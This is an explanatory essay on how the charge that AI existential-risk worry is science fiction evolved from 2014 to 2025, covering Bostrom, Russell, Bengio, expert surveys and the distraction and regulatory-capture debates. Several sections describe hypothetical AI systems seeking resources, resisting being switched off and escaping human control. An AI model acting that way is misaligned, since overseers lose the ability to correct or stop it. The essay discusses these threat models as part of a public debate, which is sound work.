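# How the science-fiction charge against concern about AI risk changed from 2014 to 2025

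## What did Musk and Hawking warn of in 2014, and why was it called science fiction?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) traced the worry to Alan Turing's 1951 warning that thinking machines might leave people "greatly humbled" as a species, and to I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "ultraintelligent machine". Most people, though, first met the idea in films, through HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or the machines in the *Terminator* series. In 2014 a few very famous people began to present it as a serious forecast, and many of the people who built AI systems replied that it was science fiction.

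That reply is the science-fiction charge, the objection that fear of AI catastrophe comes from stories or describes something too remote to take seriously. It was the main sceptical answer until 2023, when prominent AI researchers and company heads endorsed the warning and more critics began to question the motives behind it. The argument is about both human-level AI, which can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, and superintelligence, which is far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task.

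### The warnings of 2014

The physicist Stephen Hawking and three fellow scientists anticipated the charge in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), which took a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas as its starting point. They granted that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but called that dismissal potentially "our worst mistake in history". They argued that no physical law stops anyone from arranging matter to compute better than a brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. They thought that who controls AI matters in the short run, but that the long-run question is whether anyone can control it. They compared humanity's calm to learning that an alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and replying that we'll leave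 the lights on.

The Independent ran the essay on 1 May. An earlier version had circulated in April, and one blogger shared it under the title *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Only one of the four authors, Stuart Russell, worked in AI; he had co-written a standard textbook on it. The others were physicists, and critics soon held that against the whole warning.

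The fullest version of the argument came that year in *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that an AI good enough at planning and science could take over the work of improving AI, and might quickly go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It would not come to share human values just by becoming more intelligent, because a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off or change its goal. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal might therefore treat people as competitors or raw material, even without any ill will towards them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the problem, defended the book on these grounds in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*.

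Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. He made the remark in that title on 24 October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk also called AI the "biggest existential threat" and likened its builders to the man in the stories who trusts his pentagram and holy water to control the demon. Yet Musk was inclined to favour only "some regulatory oversight", national and perhaps international, as quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *Will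 the machines take over?* reported that he also said the film computer HAL 9000 would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible.

Hawking spoke again on 2 December, when he was asked about the new system he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI. He answered that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he explained that AI would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He did not mention robots or hatred, but the next day the news agency AFP compared his scenario to the film *The Terminator* in *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014).

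Critics who called the warnings science fiction were making three different claims: that human-level AI is very far off, that the fear confuses intelligence with will or malice, and that it comes from films and not from evidence. Most critics did not separate these claims, but they are better considered separately because answering one does not answer the other two.

### Human-level AI as centuries away

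Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made all three claims in one essay, Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. It appeared on 11 November 2014, between Musk's remark and Hawking's interview. Brooks thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty more years would bring AI with the "intentionality of a lizard". His reasons were technical and hard to fault as a description of the machines of 2014. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent progress, could tell pictures of cats from other pictures but gave a machine no understanding of what a cat is. A Roomba had no concept of people. Winged aircraft had flown for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and although faster computers helped, the advance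 came from working out the mathematics of stalling.

Andrew Ng gave the claim its most quotable form in early 2015. Ng had built AI systems at Google and was then at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". It might become a problem in hundreds or thousands of years, he said. He repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and in an answer on the website Quora, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, where he pointed out that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

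Other sceptics were much less sure how far off human-level AI was. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, said in February 2014, before any of the famous warnings, that people would eventually build machines to rival human intelligence. He doubted the "singularity", the runaway growth in machine intelligence that some futurists predicted. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), he compared AI research to driving through thick fog on a highway that may end at a brick wall. Tony Cohn, a professor at Leeds, told AFP that full AI would not arrive in his lifetime and was probably many decades off (Ingham and Mollard, 2014, *Artificial intelligence*). Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot and the optimist in the BBC's story, expected it within a few decades. "Very far off" could thus mean anything from a few decades to several millennia, and the earliest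 of these dates were no later than those many of the worried people had in mind.

Brooks's evidence did not support his estimate of centuries. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards, in which experts did no better than laypeople. He concluded that nobody knows, but still told everyone to relax. Kaj Sotala, one of the two researchers behind the study, objected in a comment quoted by MIRI that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident that the date is distant either. MIRI added that an observer in 1850 would have had good reason to doubt that heavier-than-air flight was near, but not to call it centuries away.

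The case for concern did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI researchers typically did. They wanted work to begin early because they thought that making such a system safe would itself take several decades. If they were right, the safety work has to be finished before human-level AI arrives, whenever that is. As MIRI put it, learning that human-level AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if a safe version was 250 years away.

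The Mars comparison is weakest here, because settlers on a crowding planet would see the trouble build up and could respond to it, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goal might leave no time to respond. Ng made a better point in the same interview when he said he did not know how to work productively on such a distant problem. That was fair in 2015, because MIRI could list research problems, but nobody could show that solving them would help with machines whose design was still unknown. Some critics partly agreed with the concern. In his 2015–16 text for the Collège de France, *Les Enjeux de la Recherche en Intelligence Artificielle*, LeCun accepted that designers would have to work out how to align machines' values with human ones, though only in a few decades. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over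 50 or 100 years. LeCun and Etzioni disagreed with Muehlhauser mostly about when to start working on the problem.

### Intelligence, will and malice

Many critics also thought the fear rested on a confusion. Brooks argued that to be evil towards people, a machine would need both an intent to do something and an understanding of human goals, and that deep learning supplied neither. Ng saw no way for the software he and his colleagues wrote to "turn evil". In *AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, Etzioni complained in December 2014 that the popular dystopia "equates intelligence with autonomy". LeCun argued that people have an instinct for self-preservation and a capacity for jealousy because of natural selection. He told Tech Insider, in Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, that AI would lack such drives unless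 someone built them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in an online discussion at Edge.org, accusing the pessimists of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Pinker's objection is a good one to the *Terminator*, but it mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, Muehlhauser pointed out that Pinker had restated one of Bostrom's premises, that intelligence and goals are separate things, and that the danger was supposed to follow from it. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would do better if it had more computers and if nobody could interrupt it, and it could seek both without having any feelings about people.

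Russell made the same point in terms of optimisation, in a reply that MIRI quoted at length. He wrote that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". If a system chooses values for n variables to maximise an objective that depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, an AI running a factory might have an objective that counts output and cost but leaves out the temperature of the river outside. If dumping hot water saves even a little money, the plan that scores best is to dump as much as possible, even though nobody programmed the AI to harm the fish. A better optimiser makes the problem worse because it finds extreme plans that a weaker one would miss. Russell also argued that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire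 resources, because these help with its assigned task, whatever the task is.

Russell's second point, that almost any goal would bring self-preservation with it, contradicts LeCun's claim that machines would lack it unless a designer added it. Nobody in 2014 could settle the disagreement, because no existing system planned well enough to test it. The philosopher John Searle went further than LeCun, arguing in a review of Bostrom's book that machines without consciousness have no real motives and so cannot set out to destroy anybody. But a chess program can capture an opponent's queen without any real desire to win, so a machine might also do harm without real motives.

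LeCun made one argument that bore on Bostrom's case. He wrote in the Collège de France text that progress in AI would be gradual and open, and that no single organisation could solve intelligence in isolation. If so, the quick jump from human-level AI to superintelligence might never happen, and people would have time to catch mistakes. Muehlhauser conceded in a piece for the World Economic Forum that the points about goals and resources did not by themselves establish a serious existential threat. The technical problem might look easier after a few decades of research, or governments might cooperate as they had over the ozone layer.

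### Films, evidence and credentials

These exchanges often referred to films. Brooks listed *2001*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, and observed that in each of them the computer decides that people cannot run things and starts killing. LeCun called a *Terminator* scenario immensely improbable. The writer Jaron Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), preferred a comparison with religion. Years later, Wilks was still arguing that science fiction had helped motivate Bostrom's book.

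An idea's origin is little evidence of whether it is true, and the optimisation argument does not depend on films about robots. The people giving the warning had made the science-fiction charge easier to bring by referring to Depp, HAL and the demon. But their critics also had a serious complaint, which Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, stated most directly. Hawking had predicted that technology would develop on its own, separately from people, and Ganascia told Ingham and Mollard that there was "no data to back this opinion". He was right about the data. In 2014, defenders of the warning could offer analogies and thought experiments about machines that did not exist, but no observed behaviour. The same lack of data undercut any confident assurance that such machines would be safe.

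Critics often responded to the lack of evidence by questioning the speakers' expertise. Brooks described the worriers as high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI". The reporter who interviewed Ng introduced Musk and Hawking as lacking close knowledge of the technology. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), published after Gates had also voiced concern, took this argument furthest. Its writer asked several "genuine A.I. researchers" for their views, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who was then fairly sceptical, and concluded that only a science fiction writer or someone outside computer science could imagine human-level intelligence "suddenly, miraculously solving itself".

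The complaint was accurate about Musk, Hawking and Gates, but it was never true of everyone who was worried, since Russell had signed the essay of May 2014. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post written to answer this complaint, listed others, such as David McAllester, a fellow of the field's main American society, who thought it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves. Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company DeepMind to Google, as the article on Ng itself mentioned. The sceptics could fairly say that such people were a minority of the researchers whom journalists called, but they needed a count to claim more than that.

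### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave a yearly Luddite Award for what it considered the worst anti-technology ideas. On 21 December 2015 it announced ten nominees, with "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse at the top of the list and Musk and Hawking named as examples (ITIF, 2015). After a month of public voting, the alarmists won with 27 percent of the vote.

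ITIF objected mainly to the warning's effect on AI research, not to its accuracy. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said in ITIF's announcement that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" spook policymakers and the public and so erode support for AI research. He wanted to speed up that research to raise productivity and wages. He added that neither Musk nor Hawking was a Luddite himself, and he noted the irony that hardly anyone put as much into AI research as Musk did. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, tied the prize to an open letter against autonomous weapons, but ITIF had listed the campaign to ban "killer robots" as a separate nominee. A post on the ACM Ubiquity blog, *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, called the awards dumb.

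The award is a sign that a second objection was developing, though an open vote among ten candidates is almost no evidence of opinion on AI. Atkinson was saying that the fear did damage, whether or not it was justified. Ng made a similar argument. He thought the real problem was the loss of jobs, and by 2017, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he was saying that hype about evil AI served to whitewash it. That is an early form of the distraction charge, the objection that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI does now.

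### What AI researchers told the pollsters

Bostrom had already surveyed the 100 most cited authors in AI. Their median estimates were a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2070. Respondents gave an average probability of 8 percent that its effects would be an "existential catastrophe", as Muehlhauser reported, and considered "on balance good" the most likely outcome, at 40 percent.

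Etzioni distrusted these numbers and collected his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, senior researchers it honours for sustained contributions. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows answered, or 41 percent. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5 percent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 percent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 percent) chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 74 of the 80 answers supported his view. MIT Technology Review published his article under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

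In November 2016, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Etzioni's single question asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself was one of the 54 respondents who had answered "more than 25 years", an answer that would have fitted Bostrom's view too. Dafoe and Russell also remarked that the same replies could have carried the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom's survey did ask about harm, and more than half of its respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 percent or higher.

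The objection holds. The answer "more than 25 years" also lumps together someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who agreed with Ng about the millennia, so the poll cannot support the claim of centuries either. It does support the sceptics by showing that very few of these fellows expected superintelligence soon, and that a quarter rejected the idea outright by answering "never". Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but otherwise stood by his data.

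AI Impacts, a research project that studies such forecasts, ran a larger survey the same year. It went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those contacted. Assuming that machines one day outperformed people at every task, the median respondent gave a 5 percent probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Respondents gave good outcomes far more weight. The low response rate leaves room for doubt about who chose to answer, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts the same criticism of later surveys in the series. But the people who gave these estimates built AI for a living.

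## What did the charge lose in 2023, when leading AI researchers joined the warning?

Those researchers answered anonymously, so their estimates did little to change who spoke for each side in public. At the time, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, spoke for the sceptics. He, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to develop deep learning. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton both joined the warning.

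### Bengio on both sides

In January 2016 Bengio's view was close to that of Brooks and Ng. When Knight (2016) asked him about Musk's demon in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, he replied that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. He said people saw striking demonstrations, connected them "with all the science fiction we've seen" and became frightened. He dismissed the idea of an AI that improves itself beyond control, saying "it's not how AI is built these days". Machines, he said, learned slowly from millions of examples and got better only at specialised tasks. He was more worried about misuse, including military uses and manipulative advertising.

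Bengio also told Knight that the field was still far from building a machine that understood language, by which he meant one that could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it. This criterion made his scepticism easier to check than Ng's remark about Mars. Seven years later, chatbots could do most of what he had described.

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, Bengio explained how his view had changed. He had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019 and understood the argument, but it did not change his work. Human-level AI still seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or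 two he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its mistakes. The next model, GPT-4, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning. He had expected that improvement to require new ideas, but OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training or better data. He now estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

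He had also come to think that human-level AI would not stay at human level. People pass on knowledge through speech at about 39 bits per second, while computers can share it many orders of magnitude faster. Bengio extended this argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, he argued, because it could copy itself and pool the experience of all the copies. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and Bengio argued, much as Bostrom had, that a system that surpassed people could do catastrophic harm unless its goals reliably included human well-being.

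The argument concludes only that somebody could build such an AI. Bengio granted that researchers might first learn to align AI with human values, but said that they had not yet done so and that a large difference in power could amplify a slight misalignment. He also described a simpler route to disaster, in which someone who wants to kill many people learns how to build the AI and gives it that goal. None of this requires a program that rewrites its own code, so his 2016 answer about self-improvement did not address his 2023 argument.

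Bengio concluded from his reading on AI safety that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He replied to those who ridiculed the fear of AI as science fiction that nuclear power and spaceflight had once been science fiction too. He thought such ridicule was as closed-minded as certainty of doom. He recalled that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 percent and thought it conservative to play down the possibility, whereas Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

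The examples of science fiction that came true are hand-picked, since plenty of it has not. Bengio also conceded much of Ganascia's 2014 complaint by acknowledging that nobody has experience with machines more capable than people, or statistics on which of them are safe.

### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

Hinton's change of mind became public first. He left Google in the spring of 2023 and told a newspaper that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". According to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted "very responsibly".

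On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatures on the first day.

Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, and David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing system AlphaGo. It noted that no leader from Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed. Some signatories, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, had no AI business to promote.

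The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people found difficult to raise, and to show how many experts took them seriously. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the text to one sentence because a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. A signature therefore shows that someone took the risk of extinction seriously, but not when they expected the danger or how likely they thought it was.

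### Which early claims survived

The complaint that the people worried about AI lacked expertise lost the most credibility. In 2015 a journalist could write that only people outside computer science worried about AI risk, but after May 2023 that was plainly false. Critics could still say that the worried experts were a minority, a claim that surveys can test.

The claim that human-level AI was centuries away also lost credibility, though less decisively. Two of the people who knew the technology best had sharply cut their estimates and could point to working systems as the reason. But knowing how neural networks learn does not make someone a good forecaster, and Bengio had already misjudged the pace of progress once.

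The dispute over will and malice changed little. Bengio's argument that a machine would seek power as a means to its assigned goal was essentially the one Russell had made in 2014. Bengio still had no dangerous system to show, and he wrote that AI systems capable of escaping human control did not yet exist.

LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, still rejected the risk on technical grounds. He argued that language models had little grasp of the physical world and could not really plan, so making them larger would not produce human-level AI. He also argued that engineers could build controls into whatever designs did produce it. Bengio had based his estimate of 5 to 20 years largely on the progress that came from making models larger, so if LeCun was right about scale, the estimate lost its main support. But LeCun's argument about scale did not show that a later design would be safe.

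### What surveys found after 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the autumn of 2023, on a much larger scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, 15 percent of those contacted. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent for most wordings. But 68.3 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

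The respondents' dates, like Bengio's, moved earlier. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A random subset of the respondents, asked instead when machines could do every *occupation*, gave 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the gap of about 70 years is a reason not to rely heavily on either date.

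But their pessimism did not grow. The share who saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 48 percent in 2022 and 38 percent in 2023, though Grace and colleagues had also widened the pool of researchers from two publication venues to six. More than half of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many researchers evidently thought both that the public was confused and that the risk was worth taking seriously.

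Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take part because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, Scientific American reported. In 2025, Grace responded in *FAQ* to a related worry, that alarmed researchers had been more eager to reply. Grace pointed out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent.

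That is a good reply about who took part, but it does not answer Dietterich's complaint. The median rose to 10 percent when the question specified extinction through human inability to control AI, even though this cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. The survey is strong evidence that concern was common among researchers, but only weak evidence of how large the danger is.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) put the question very differently in a newer survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* They asked researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, and analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Only 3.4 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, against 10.6 percent for malicious use and 8.8 percent for misinformation. Another 4.0 percent concerned alignment and control, as Karanam acknowledged in *Are AI researchers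 concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Hype worried 5.1 percent, including one researcher who still made the science-fiction charge, complaining that people treat AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the focus on extinction, and it does correct any impression that most AI researchers think about extinction first. But it does not contradict the 2023 survey, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may still worry most about fraud or unemployment. The sample is also weaker in one respect, because only about 4 percent of the people invited responded.

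Experts who rated individual risks in late 2025 sounded more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. But a catastrophe was defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far below extinction.

### The warning as marketing and decoy

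Once the signatories included the heads of AI companies, critics could now ask why people would warn against their own products. The columnist Brian Merchant had answered that question two months before the CAIS statement. He wrote that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI ...". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated the line on the day the statement appeared.

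Wong (2023) gathered the critics' case that week in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an article for The Atlantic. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told him that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called it a "ghost story" that people were using to hijack attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said that the "sci-fi narrative" distracted from harms that people could start to tackle at once. Wong's examples included racist facial recognition and biased medical diagnoses. He also wrote that the supposed apocalypse "remains science fiction", so the older objection remained, but critics now also attributed a motive to people who raised the risk.

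Whittaker also argued on technical grounds that GPT-4 was "just more data and parameters", with no fundamental change in how such systems work. Bengio described GPT-4 in nearly the same way but drew the opposite conclusion. He had expected reasoning like GPT-4's to require a new idea, so if more data and parameters could produce it, fewer obstacles might remain than he had thought.

The marketing charge is a plausible account of the executives' motives, but it is hard to prove. Hendrycks pointed out to Wong that the company leaders who signed might be sincere, and Altman had written about the threat before OpenAI existed. Bender pointed to a real inconsistency when she replied, "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" But people in a race may sincerely fear where it leads and still not want to lose it. The charge fits Bengio badly, since he was questioning the worth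 of his own life's work, and it doesn't fit McKibben at all. Knowing a seller's motive also doesn't establish whether the product is dangerous.

Some critics made their case without relying on motive. On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of a technology have historically come from the people who control it.

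### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction charge can be tested, unlike a claim about private motives. If the charge is right, people who hear about extinction should care less about the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain. Each treatment group saw five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

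Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably lower their concern about present harms, and in the first experiment it raised their rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. The best evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines cut the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

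This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge. It is weaker evidence about people who read such headlines every day for a year. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas legislators and funders can't spend the same hour or grant on two problems. Raji and Whittaker were mostly talking about regulation, which the experiments did not test.

Several philosophers and social scientists have examined that institutional version of the charge. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated it as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, leads companies to frame discussion around the future, and turns legislators' attention towards future AI. The second premise is that these effects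 distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found both premises "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation than fear. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. They conceded that some trade-offs were real. For example, cleaning bias out of training data might do little against an existential danger, so the two concerns could require different work.

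Their examples show that governments can attend to both kinds of risk, but not how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. A reader who gives Altman's warning less weight because of his job should do the same with this argument, but the affiliation is no reason to reject it.

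Press coverage could help fill the gap, since newspapers also have limited space. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often took up existential themes. A count of headlines would show distraction only if stories about present harms also became rarer as stories about extinction became more common.

Wong returned to the subject in August 2025 with *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), whose subheading described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss". Bender was still critical in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

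The distraction charge came up again that September in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems like people. The review contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". It treats the charge as still contested because the experiments measured what individuals worry about, but not who sets the agenda, who gets the funding or what regulators look at.

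## Is the warning a way for AI companies to shape regulation?

More specifically, some critics accused AI companies of stressing the danger to get laws that suited them. They were alleging regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by burdening smaller rivals.

In the case of AI, capture would begin with a leading company telling legislators that advanced AI could be catastrophic and asking for rules to match, such as a government licence to build large models or expensive safety tests before release. The rules would cost the leading company money too, but much of the cost is the same for a firm of any size. A $2 million audit hardly matters to a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but it could bankrupt a startup with ten employees. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter, may be unable to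 comply however much they spend, because they can't monitor or switch off copies that other people run. The leading company would then have fewer competitors, which may be worth more to it than the cost of compliance.

Sam Altman gave critics some reason for suspicion. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that the government should license companies to develop AI, and he threatened to pull OpenAI's services out of the European Union if the EU overregulated AI. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?* suggested that he might favour rules about remote dangers because Congress could not pass them soon. This differs from the accusation that AI companies want regulation to shut out rivals, because a company with that aim should push for a strict law, while a company that wants to be left alone should praise regulation in general and oppose actual bills.

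### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out the first accusation in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on the firm's website. He used an economic model named after two groups from the American prohibition of alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink ruined lives. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the ban closed down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are those who would profit from rules that keep out competition.

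Andreessen's main example was banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. Andreessen wrote that the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. But their growth doesn't show that the law caused it.

Andreessen accepted that the Baptists could be sincere, and even right, and still give cover to bootleggers. He therefore needed separate arguments against the danger itself, and he mostly returned to the science-fiction charge. He traced the fear to *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films, and wrote that AI would no more come alive "than your toaster will". Stuart Russell had already answered this with his argument about optimisation, which does not require a machine to be alive. Andreessen made a better point when he asked what testable hypothesis the worriers had, though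 the theory of regulatory capture also needs a testable hypothesis.

The comparison with Prohibition is also imperfect because bootleggers ignored the ban, whereas a law on AI would bind the companies that Andreessen suspected of wanting it. Those companies would profit only if the law cost their rivals more than it cost them, so whether the accusation holds depends on the law's details.

### Ng and LeCun in October 2023

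Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, took up the accusation in October 2023. He told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", as quoted in Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023). Ng still thought the danger was remote, but he now also had an explanation for why people in his own field kept talking about it.

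That same weekend, Yann LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. He was replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had written that the arguments for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone", according to DailyAI. LeCun most feared that regulation would wipe out open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of the technology.

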